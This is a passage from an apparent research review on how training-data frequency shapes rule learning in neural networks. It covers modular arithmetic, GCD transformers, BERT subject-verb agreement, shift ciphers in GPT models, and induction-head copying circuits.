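
### Why frequency still matters once the rule exists

Even if a network has learned the rule and applies it to every input, an input's frequency in the training data can still affect how far the right answer scores above the others. The following model illustrates this but leaves out most of what happens in a real network.

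Let *m* be the margin for one item, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of its only rival. The network is right whenever *m* is above zero. It gives the right answer the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*m*), and the loss is −ln *p*. Raising the margin a little lowers the loss at the rate 1 − *p*, which equals 1/(1 + e^*m*). So each appearance of the item raises its margin, but by less and less as the network becomes more confident. If the item appears with frequency *f*, then

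d*m*/d*t* = *f* / (1 + e^*m*)

Moving the terms in *m* to one side gives (1 + e^*m*) d*m* = *f* d*t*. If the margin starts at zero, integrating both sides gives

*m* + e^*m* = 1 + *ft*

Here *ft* is the number of times the item has appeared so far, with the units chosen so that the learning rate is 1.

Now suppose the rest of the prompt adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the margin. The network makes an error whenever the noise pushes the margin below zero.

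| Appearances (*ft*) | Margin | Probability of the right answer, undisturbed | Error rate with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 0.99999 | under 0.000001% |

The error rate is 0.03% for an item that has appeared 1,000 times and 14% for one that has appeared 10 times. The network applies the same rule to both, and without the disturbance it would get both right every time.

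After many appearances, the margin is close to ln(*ft*), so an item that is 100 times as common keeps a margin about ln 100 = 4.6 larger, however long training lasts. But the difference in accuracy shrinks. If training lasts 100 times longer, the rarer item reaches 1,000 appearances and its error rate also falls to 0.03%. From then on, the difference between the items would show mainly in their log-probabilities.

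The equation does not depend on where the scores come from. A stored answer would grow stronger in the same way, so the model is not evidence for computation over retrieval. It shows how easily a procedure trained on uneven data can produce a gradient, as copying did in the Pythia models.

### Shared parts and parts that belong to one item

The equation assumes that only an item's own appearances in training raise its margin. In a real procedure, items share much of the computation. In modular addition, every training sum helps tune the parts that combine the sines and cosines and score the answers, but the network learns where to put 50 on its circles only from sums that contain 50.

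The frequency gradient should be smaller when inputs share more of the procedure. If they shared all of it, training on common inputs would help rare ones equally, and there would be no gradient. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied was trained on about 68 sums containing each number, so its data favoured none of them. If only three had contained 50, the network might have put 50 in slightly the wrong place on each circle. It would then have been more likely to get any sum containing 50 wrong, while the rest of the procedure worked normally.

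AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, argue that the embeddings of rare tokens stagnate during training. A token's embedding gets a useful update only when the token appears in the current batch of examples, but weight decay shrinks it at every step. If a token appears in a share *p* of the batches, the average change per step is

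change in embedding = −*η* (*λe* + *pg*)

where *e* is the embedding, *η* the learning rate, *λ* the strength of the weight decay, and *g* the gradient, which gives the direction that would increase the loss. The embedding stops changing when *λe* = −*pg*. With equal gradients, a token that appears in 1% of batches would end up with an embedding one fiftieth the size of that of a token in 50% of batches. The real difference is probably smaller, because a poorly learned token causes more errors and so gets larger gradients.

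They tested the idea on simple networks without attention, using arithmetic modulo 97. When the training set contained some numbers much more often than others, the networks fitted it but generalized poorly. Networks generalized faster from training sets that represented the numbers evenly than from random ones, but this advantage mostly disappeared with batches of more than about 512 examples, which contain nearly every number. That fits the idea that missed updates slow the network down. The poor results with uneven training sets are weaker evidence, because those sets also contain fewer different sums for each rare number. The network may simply have had too little information about those numbers, however often it updated their embeddings.

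In another test, they made the embeddings learn ten times as fast as the rest of the network, and it generalized sooner on all four tasks. So the embeddings do seem to delay generalization in these networks, although this does not show that the rare ones are responsible. AlquBoj and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to transformers.

#### How few examples are enough

Even a few examples of a rare kind can make a large difference. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) trained networks to sort points into four classes. Each class consisted of two subclasses, each a separate cloud of generated points. All the clouds were equally far apart, so the location of one gave no clue to the location of another.

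Removing a subclass from the training data entirely left accuracy on the test set stuck at a lower level. When even a small share of the subclass remained, the networks eventually generalized, long after they had fitted the training data. The paper gives 1% as an example of a sufficient share, but its graphs of the direct comparison use 20%. In a training set of 4,000 points with one subclass in every class cut to 1%, each rare subclass would have 10 examples and each of the others 990.

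The margin equation gives a similar result. The time an item needs to reach a given margin is inversely proportional to its frequency, so an item with 1% of the usual frequency takes 100 times as long, and one that never appears never reaches it. But the equation leaves out weight decay, which Carvalho and colleagues think contributed to the late improvement.

In a second dataset, the subclasses of each class lay close together, and the networks generalized even to subclasses that were missing from training. Whether a rare kind of input needs its own training examples therefore depends on how much it has in common with the other kinds.

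*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a task whose shared and separate parts are easy to tell apart. The networks took three images of handwritten digits and output their sum. Some digits were much more common than others in training, and 9 was the rarest. The test used combinations with at least one 9, most of which were not in the training data.

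A network that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. Both networks learned from the same uneven data, so the difference came from their design. The first network could use everything it learned about a 9 in any sum.

Zhou and colleagues then added handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks of the better design that had memorized their training data could add two of these characters that had never appeared together. Networks with strong weight decay had not memorized the data and did much worse. Weight decay favours the general circuit in modular addition, but here it removed what the network had learned from a single example.

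### Greatest common divisors

A network can follow a rule so strictly that researchers can predict all its mistakes, and still be much more accurate on common cases. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers, each up to a million. The networks saw only a tiny fraction of the trillion possible pairs, so they could not have answered new pairs by retrieval.

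In randomly chosen pairs, some answers are far more common than others. The probability that the greatest common divisor is *k* is

P(*k*) = 6 / (π²*k*²)

This gives 61% for 1, but only about 0.08% for 27. When Charton wrote the numbers in base 10, the network got 84.7% of random pairs right. But it had learned only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100, so it would have got about 13% right on a test with the same number of pairs for each answer.

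The errors are predictable because the network has learned a list of divisors and outputs the largest one that divides both numbers. In base 10, the list contains 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and some others, but not 3 or 7. The network therefore outputs 5 when the greatest common divisor is 15, and 1 when it is 7. It gave the same output for 99.9% of pairs with the same greatest common divisor.

The list of learned answers depends on difficulty as well as frequency. An answer of 3 is about 44 times as common as an answer of 20, yet the base-10 network learned 20 but not 3. The last two digits show whether a number is divisible by 20, while testing for divisibility by 3 requires all the digits. Comparing common and rare answers would therefore mix the effects of frequency and difficulty.

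Charton tested the effect of the training data by changing it while keeping the task the same. In base 30, a network trained on ordinary random pairs took 660 epochs to learn 27 of the 100 answers. When Charton replaced 5% of the training data with pairs chosen so that every answer was equally common, the network learned 27 answers in 175 epochs. More practice on rare answers made the network learn them sooner, but the same change did not help with much larger bases.

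The network also learned answers in groups. When it learned to test for divisibility by 25 in base 30, it began to get the answers 50, 75 and 100 right at the same time, because it could already test for divisibility by 2, 3 and 4. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) reports something similar in a small transformer that computed powers modulo numbers up to 100. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100%. Stored answers for one modulus would not help with another, so the joint rise suggests that the transformer had learned something that all multiples of 23 share.

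Groups like these can weaken the link between an item's frequency and the model's accuracy on it. In base 30, an answer of 100 is 16 times as rare as an answer of 25, but the network learned both at the same time. If a rare answer shares its hardest step with a common one, the model's accuracy on the rare answer may depend on how frequent that step is, not on how frequent the answer is.

### When repetition helps the rule

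Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that repeating training examples many times can help a network learn a general rule, rather than only memorize the examples. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters on about a billion examples of the greatest common divisor task. Networks that saw a new pair of numbers every time learned 27 of the 100 answers on average, while those that saw the same 25 million pairs about 42 times each learned 62. The networks were tested on pairs they had not seen in training.

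The difference was even larger for multiplication modulo 67, with numbers up to a million. Each network trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats. None of the 30 networks trained without repeats learned the task, and they always answered 0. Of the 25 networks trained on 50 million examples, each shown 12 times, 7 learned it almost perfectly.

Charton and Kempe also tried repeating only some of the data. For the greatest common divisor task, they chose 50,000 pairs at random, drew a quarter of the training examples from these, and used new pairs for the rest. Each of the chosen pairs appeared about 3,000 times. The networks learned 67 answers on average, compared with 25 without the repeated set. Choosing the repeated pairs more carefully, for example by favouring small numbers or rare answers, brought little or no further improvement. The benefit seems to come from seeing exactly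 the same example again, though Charton and Kempe do not know why.

They distinguish this from grokking because their models generalized without a long delay after fitting the training data, and because their training sets contained millions of examples rather than hundreds or thousands. But in both cases, evidence that a model saw some examples many times does not show that it answers new questions by recalling them. Repetition can also help without producing a frequency gradient, since the repeated pairs here were a random sample and performance improved on new pairs in general.

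Too much repetition caused memorization. With a million distinct pairs, the greatest common divisor networks learned fastest at first, but they soon overfit and stopped improving after learning 21 answers. In the multiplication task, no network trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples learned the rule.

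## A correct rule with poorly learned words and strong habits

The small arithmetic networks show how training can produce a rule that works better on some inputs than on others. But a model can also make errors when its rule is correct. It may misread a rare word and apply the rule to the wrong input, or it may give a common answer when the correct one is rare. In both cases the model will do better on common material. Subject-verb agreement in English is a good place to look for these errors because the rule is simple and covers every noun and verb.

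### Subject–verb agreement in BERT

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, studied this rule in BERT, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They hid the verb in a sentence, as in "The section ___ nothing", and checked whether BERT gave a higher score to "adds" or "add". They trained their own copies of BERT on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they could count how often each word had appeared.

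They compared three hypotheses. An ideal rule follower identifies the subject and verb as singular or plural and matches them every time. An item-by-item learner only records which words occur together, without categories such as singular and plural. A rule follower with noisy observations has the right rule and categories, but sometimes puts a word in the wrong category.

| Hypothesis | Subject and verb never seen together | Effect of word frequency | Source of errors |
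|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule follower | As accurate as on seen pairs | None | No errors |
| Item-by-item learner | Poor | Strong | No record, or a weak one, for these words |
| Rule follower with noisy observations | Accurate if it identifies both words correctly | Rare words cause more errors | Taking a singular word for a plural one, or the reverse |

An unseen pair is a held-out combination because the training text contained both words but never in the same sentence. Natural sentences often contain other clues to the right verb, such as "two" before the subject, so Wei and colleagues also built nonsense sentences in which the subject is the only clue. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames into about 7.5 million sentences such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect."

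For comparison, they calculated how often two simple methods would be wrong. One always picks the more common form of the verb, and the other looks up which form occurred more often with this subject. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Method | Natural, seen pair | Natural, unseen pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
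| Pair lookup | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

The lookup performs at chance on unseen pairs. BERT did far better, so it was not relying on stored pairs. But it still made errors, which an ideal rule follower would not have done.

Stored pairs may still have helped a little. For the nonsense sentences, the formula given earlier for the share of stored answers yields (17.6 − 15.6) / 17.6, or about 11% of the seen pairs. This is probably too high, because two common words are more likely to have appeared together in a sentence than two rare ones, and BERT does better on common words anyway. For natural sentences the formula gives about 63%, but that estimate is less reliable. It has the same problem, and the test sentences came from Wikipedia, like the training text, so BERT may have seen some of them word for word.

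### Changing how often BERT saw a verb

BERT made fewer errors on verbs that were more common in its training text. But common verbs differ from rare ones in other ways, so Wei and colleagues controlled the frequencies directly. They chose 60 verbs whose singular and plural forms each occurred at least 10,000 times in Wikipedia, removed every sentence that contained them, and then put a set number back. They trained nine new BERT models this way, with each verb form appearing 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 times. The singular and plural forms were always equally common, so neither had an advantage.

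The error rate on these verbs fell steadily as their frequency rose. The models' training texts differed in size by less than 1%, so verb frequency was almost certainly the cause.

An item-by-item learner would also improve with frequency. But if BERT is a noisy rule follower, it should choose the wrong verb only when it has misjudged the number (singular or plural) of the subject or the verb. As a hypothetical example, if it misjudged the subject in 10% of sentences and the verb in 5%, it should choose the wrong form in at most 15%.

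To measure these misjudgements, Wei and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. One probe used the activations at the position of the hidden verb to predict whether the sentence needed a singular or a plural. The other used the activations at a visible verb, with the noun hidden, to predict the verb's number. They trained the verb probe on 331 other verbs and tested it on the 60, so it could not memorize the number of each test verb.

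The subject probe did equally well in all nine models, as expected, since the nouns had not changed. The verb probe made many errors on rare verbs and fewer as the verbs became more common. The sum of the two probes' error rates was close to BERT's own error rate on agreement. BERT seems to have learned the agreement rule, but not to have reliably learned whether rare verbs were singular or plural.

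BERT needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples to learn whether a verb was singular or plural. In principle one is enough, because anyone who reads "All of the dogs dax" can tell that "dax" is plural without knowing what it means.

The match is limited evidence because it is only between overall rates, so BERT and the probes could still be failing on different sentences. Probing also doesn't change BERT's activations, so activation patching would give stronger evidence that BERT's choice depends on the verb's number.

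### When one form is much more common

The noisy rule follower does not explain all of BERT's errors. In the original training text, one form of a verb could be far more common than the other. For example, "combat" was 102 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its competitor, BERT chose wrongly in only 2.2% of nonsense sentences. When the competitor was at least 16 times as common as the correct form, BERT chose wrongly in 62.5%. This is worse than guessing, so failing to identify the words cannot be the only cause.

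Verbs with one form much more common than the other may be unusual in other ways, so Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of this imbalance by retraining BERT. They held one form of each of the 60 verbs at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. To avoid favouring singulars or plurals, they varied the singular form of 30 verbs and the plural form of the other 30. As the varied form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose frequency was fixed.

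This time, the verb probe's error rate did not rise with the frequency of the competitor. The retrained models still encoded the number of the correct form, but they increasingly chose the other form.

Wei and colleagues give two possible explanations and do not choose between them. BERT may apply the rule and then override it in favour of the common form, or it may have no rule for such verbs. The first explanation would account for the good results on balanced verbs without assuming that BERT handles different verbs differently.

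### Adding the rule and the habit together

Bayes' rule shows how the output prior, a model's pull towards common answers, can combine with a rule it has learned. For two possible answers *A* and *B* to an input *x*,

P(*A* | *x*) / P(*B* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *A*) / P(*x* | *B*)] × [P(*A*) / P(*B*)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of *A* over *B* = evidence from the rule + log of the ratio of prior frequencies

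In the sentence "The treaty ___ piracy", *A* is "combats" and *B* is "combat". The prior term is ln(1/102), or −4.6. Suppose BERT's representations of "treaty" and the two verb forms favour "combats" by 20 to 1. The evidence term is then ln 20 = 3.0, and the sum is −1.6, which gives "combats" a probability of 16%. The model therefore predicts "combat", although the rule clearly favoured the right answer.

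| Sentence | Evidence for the right form | Evidence term | Prior term | Probability of the right form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The treaty combats piracy", equally common forms | 20 to 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| "The treaty combats piracy", actual frequencies | 20 to 1 | 3.0 | −4.6 | 16% |
| "The treaty combats piracy", actual frequencies | 1,000 to 1 | 6.9 | −4.6 | 91% |
| "The treaties combat piracy", actual frequencies | 20 to 1 | 3.0 | +4.6 | 99.95% |

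Given the same 20 to 1 evidence, the model is nearly always right about "combat" and usually wrong about "combats". If we measured only accuracy, we would see it rise steeply with frequency, and the model might seem to have memorized the common form.

The sum also connects the two kinds of error. Misreading a rare word weakens the evidence term, so the prior determines more of the answers. A perfect rule would make the evidence infinitely strong, and the prior would have no effect. An output prior therefore affects the output only when the model is uncertain about the answer, and better training should reduce its effect.

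The equation describes BERT's behaviour, and BERT need not contain two separate numbers that it adds. The right prior is also hard to measure. The count of 102 to 1 includes "combat" as a noun, which should not matter in a position that needs a verb. The equation works just as well for a model that retrieves, if its stored link is too weak to determine the answer alone.

### Shift ciphers from 2023 to 2026

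The right answer in a shift cipher can be any string of letters, so researchers can make it as likely or unlikely as they want without changing the rule. *Embers of Autoregression* used this in 2023 to test the same Bayesian argument on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the common 13-place shift, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumbled sentence of unlikely words.

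The researchers then changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, such as "own" to "owl" in a sentence about building a bridge. Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "their owl" back into "their own", and "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others". The rest of the sentence was often right, so the model was decoding most letters but getting the unlikely ones wrong.

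GPT-4's answers were closer to the correct text for ciphers it knew better. It decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its answers were on average 3.4 single-letter edits from the correct text with a shift of 13, and 68.4 with a shift of 10. Some of the answers for a shift of 10 were famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". In terms of the equation, the evidence had almost no influence, so the prior determined the answer.

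The prior also depends on the rest of the prompt. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence about a decision, it wrote about a "decryption", a much rarer word but a likely one after instructions about ciphers. Word counts from the training text would not show this effect of the prompt.

Numbers can have the same effect. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number was (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with how large it was (0.70). A further test separated the two by using numbers at least twice as common in web text as their neighbours. The models did much better on lists of those lengths than on lists one or two items longer or shorter.

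#### Where the likely word takes over

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested models by having them write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word, which shows whether the steps or the final answer went wrong. Every string had seven letters and exactly two tokens, so length and tokenization could not explain the results. Some were probable words, such as "mariner", and others were nonsense, such as "xcbrouw".

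The table gives GPT-4's results for 100 strings of each kind. "Steps right" means that the letters it wrote out spell the correct answer.

| Cipher and string | Steps right | Final answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, probable word | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| Shift of 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Shift of 13, probable word | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
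| Shift of 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4's steps were right equally often for probable words and for nonsense. The whole difference between 70% and 26% arose when it put the letters together. For example, if the steps give S, T, A, Z, the model may still write "STAY". This corrects the steps if the last letter should have been Y, but introduces an error if the answer was "STAZ". With probable words, GPT-4 corrected wrong letters far more often than it changed right ones.

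The result for nonsense strings with a shift of 13 is odd. GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps 19 times, compared with once for a shift of 4, even though no likely word could have guided it. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second way to decode this common cipher, going directly from the coded text to the answer from memory. A stored table of the cipher's letter pairs would be enough to do this.

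For other shifts, the errors look like those of a noisy calculation. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, which is the same as moving one place in the other direction. For shifts of 20 to 23, many of GPT-4's wrong letters came from moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. Recalling stored words would not explain these mistakes. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers but kept the arithmetic the same, GPT-4 was almost always right. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends on the cipher itself.

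So the same model computed, probably used a memorized table for one cipher, and favoured likely words in its answers. A single trend of better performance on more frequent inputs could not have separated these three behaviours. Prabhakar and colleagues needed a task in which they could independently vary the length of the calculation, the frequency of the cipher and the probability of the answer.

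#### Reasoning models and newer tests

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the company's first model trained specifically to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* found that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

The two frequency effects combined much as the equation predicts. When the answer was very likely, o1 did about equally well on a shift of 13 and the much rarer shift of 12, but when the answer was less likely, it did better on 13. A strong prior can make up for weak evidence, so the difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar cipher shows only when the prior doesn't favor the answer.

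Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of random letters. These are the shares it decoded correctly when free to write out its steps:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Random words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu think the simplest explanation is that GPT-4o had memorized how certain words look when enciphered. That could have helped with a shift of 3, where enciphered words are fairly common online and real words had their largest advantage. But enciphered words are much rarer for a shift of 9, and real words still had a 36-point advantage. An output prior explains that more easily, since it favours real words under any cipher. Random words may also be harder for other reasons, such as splitting into more tokens. With 25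 texts, the differences between 28%, 32% and 40% could be chance.

Chat models and reasoning models also make different kinds of errors. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that chat models tended to produce fluent text that did not match the structure of the original, while reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed closer to that structure even when they did not decode the text exactly. This fits a stronger evidence term in the reasoning models, though it does not measure the prior directly.

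By early 2025 the best reasoning models had nearly mastered the task when the answer was a probable string. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models on all 25 shifts with a simple prompt to reason step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 98.4% right, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 30.4% for Llama 3.1 70B. But the test used only the most probable strings from the set that Prabhakar and colleagues had built. A strong prior helps a model on those strings, so the 98.4% score shows that rare shifts are no longer an obstacle but is weak evidence of accuracy on unlikely answers.

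Models released since then can solve much harder cipher problems. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, from 2026, introduces a benchmark of 191 tasks drawn mainly from competitions to choose encryption standards. Five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. A shift cipher should be trivial for such models, but they may still lean towards likely answers. A test of this would need nonsense strings long enough to cause some errors, or a comparison of log-probabilities or token counts.

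### How many appearances are enough?

BERT needed 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a verb was singular or plural. Facts can take many more, at least before a model represents them in a simple form. Merullo and colleagues looked for this form in the linear transformations described earlier, which stand in for a model's steps from a subject, such as France, to an answer, such as Paris. If **s** is the list of activations for the subject at a middle layer, and **o** is the final list from which the model produces the answer, the approximation is

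**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" approximated how a model gets from a subject to an answer, such as from a country to its capital, by multiplying the subject's activations by a matrix *W* and adding a vector **b**. It estimated *W* and **b** from eight examples of a relation, then used them on other subjects. When this works, the same *W* and **b** apply to every country, and the information specific to France is in the activations for "France". So even factual recall can have a part shared across items and a part specific to one item.

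Merullo and colleagues counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if edits based on the transformation changed the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time. The relations that reliably passed this mark were those whose subjects and answers had appeared together often enough on average:

| Model | Parameters | Average joint appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
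| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The larger models needed fewer appearances, though three models are too few to establish a trend. These thresholds are also averages over whole relations, so a model may learn a particular capital before or after its thousandth encounter with it.

The link between frequency and representation is strong enough that frequency can be estimated from representation. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate, from measurements of these transformations in OLMo, how often an answer had appeared in the training text. Applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's log-probabilities and accuracy. This could help when a developer releases a model but not its training text, though individual estimates can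 be far off. For Princess Diana, who appears 27,094 times, the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. Estimates of how often a subject and its answer appeared together were barely better than guessing the average.

A model can also succeed at a relation that falls far below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, and edits based on the linear transformation worked 44% of the time. Yet with five examples in the prompt, the model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars. Merullo and colleagues do not know how it does this. At one point in training, the transformation for linking foods to countries worked 65% of the time, while the model's accuracy was still only 42%. A model may therefore answer correctly about a rare item that it represents poorly by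 one measure, so a frequency effect in its activations needs a separate check against its answers.

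## A copying circuit on common and rare tokens

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model needs information about whether each word is singular or plural. Copying requires much less. If a prompt contains "river lamp" and later "river" again, a model can continue with "lamp" without using either word's meaning, because the answer is already in the prompt. Copying is also one of the few abilities whose mechanism researchers have traced in language models, so they can check whether models use the same mechanism for rare and common words.

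### How an induction head copies

The mechanism depends on an attention head called an induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 models. Call the repeated token A and the token that followed it B, so that the prompt reads A B … A and the copied continuation is B. Two heads in different layers produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. The position of B now holds a record that A came just before it.
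2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with these records. The record at B's position matches, so the head attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies B from there to the final position, which raises B's score as the next token.

This takes at least two layers. The induction head can find B only through a record of A at B's position, and the previous-token head must write that record in an earlier layer, so models with a single layer have no induction heads.

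To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models random sequences of tokens that repeated. They classed a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence and raised that token's score. Stored phrases could not have helped, because the sequences were random. They concluded that these heads carry out a simple algorithm rather than rely on a table of which words usually follow which. If token A was followed by token B earlier, the heads raise B's score when A appears again, and they write that this rule "applies regardless of what A and B are".

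A footnote qualifies this, saying that some heads may specialize in certain kinds of A or B. The tests used to score each head also left out the most and least common tokens, so they could not have shown a difference on those tokens.

Real heads only approximate the rule. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealized versions. Idealized attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact A B … A matching recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

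Training frequency could affect such a circuit without changing the rule. A head divides its attention among positions according to a score *s* for each one:

attention to position *i* = e^*sᵢ* / (sum of e^*s* over all positions)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right position competes with 20 others that each score 0. If A is common and its record matches with a score of 5, the right position gets 148 / (148 + 20) = 88% of the attention. If A is rare, with a poorly trained embedding, and the match scores only 2, the right position gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 20) = 27%. The output prior could also matter, because a rare B starts with a lower score than a common one, so the same boost from the induction head may not make it the top answer.

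### Copying random tokens

Niu and colleagues tested the claim that copying works for any A and B. Each prompt contained a sequence of random tokens, a target token, a gap of more random tokens, and then the first sequence again. The model was right if it gave the target the highest probability. With ten tokens in both the sequence and the gap, and common English words as the tokens, these were the results for some of the Pythia models:

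| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70 million | 4.8% |
| 160 million | 51.8% |
| 410 million | 99.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 98.7% |
| 12 billion | 99.9% |

The sequences were random, so the larger models could not have retrieved the answers.

Niu and colleagues then divided the tokenizer's vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 tokens and built the sequences from one range at a time. Tokens later in the vocabulary tend to be rarer. Accuracy fell as token position rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 in the models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and −0.76 in the one with 12 billion. These correlations measure how consistently accuracy fell, so even a small drop can produce a strong one if it is steady enough. Still, the models were less accurate on rarer tokens even though they were not retrieving.

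After 1,000 training steps, when copying first appeared, the correlation between accuracy and token index had a strength of about 0.95. It weakened to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there. The accuracy gap between ranges was similar across model sizes, and Niu and colleagues argue that longer training or larger models probably wouldn't close it.

Copying can also develop later than other skills. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy at copying random strings stayed low until 10 billion and jumped at 15 billion. They compare this to grokking, but the comparison is loose because copying is only a small part of predicting ordinary text, so the overall loss is a poor measure of it.

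Lv and colleagues also varied the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters. The models learned to copy after about 38,000 updates regardless of batch size, so doubling the batch size doubled the amount of text they needed. Two models may therefore have seen a token equally often and still differ in how well they copy, because one has had more updates.

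Niu and colleagues conclude that this kind of ability is neither memorization of the training text nor an independent symbolic algorithm. The evidence against memorization is strong, but whether they are right to reject an algorithm depends on what counts as one. Their results rule out a procedure that is equally reliable for every token, and contradict the claim that it makes no difference which tokens A and B are. The results do not rule out a single procedure that fails more often when the match is weak or the output prior favours another token. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish such a procedure from separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens.

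### Do rare words use a different circuit?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such a difference inside five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They counted every token in the Pile, kept only whole lowercase words that are single tokens, and sorted these into four frequency bands of 703 words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. The bands range from about 1.3 to about 186 occurrences per million tokens. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency.

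Each prompt contained five random words, a target, ten other words, and the first five again, all from the same band. To find the circuit for a band, Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated method called ACDC, which starts with the whole network and tests the connections between its parts one by one. It replaces the connection's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, which has random words in place of the repeated ones. If the output barely changes, ACDC discards the connection, and the connections left at the end form the circuit.

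They ran this three times for each condition in each model, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The average share of connections kept in a circuit ranged from 3% in the largest model to 31% in the smallest. Removing a circuit from its model reduced copying accuracy to zero or very nearly zero.

#### Different connections

To compare two circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either:

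overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one)

For example, two circuits of 1,000 connections that share 600 have an overlap of 600 / 1,400 = 0.43. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands in all five models, and the difference was statistically reliable.

Two other results could be read as signs of a special circuit for rare words. In the four larger models, the circuits for the rarest band were bigger than those for the most common. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of answers right on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands got 71.7% right on rarer words.

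But the difference in overlap between same-band and different-band pairs was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. Rerunning the method on new words from the same band replaced about 44% of the circuit's connections, and using words from a different band replaced about 46%. Only 21% to 27% of the connections found in that model appeared in all three runs for a band. Yet in every model, circuits from different runs worked about equally well on one another's test prompts.

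Redundancy can explain this. If either of two connections can carry the same information, ACDC discards the first because removing it has no effect, then keeps the second because the network now needs it. A tiny difference between two sets of prompts can determine which connection ACDC keeps, so the resulting circuits will look different even though the network processes both sets in the same way.

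#### The same function

Running each circuit on the other bands is a better test of whether rare words have their own mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added those they classed as specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

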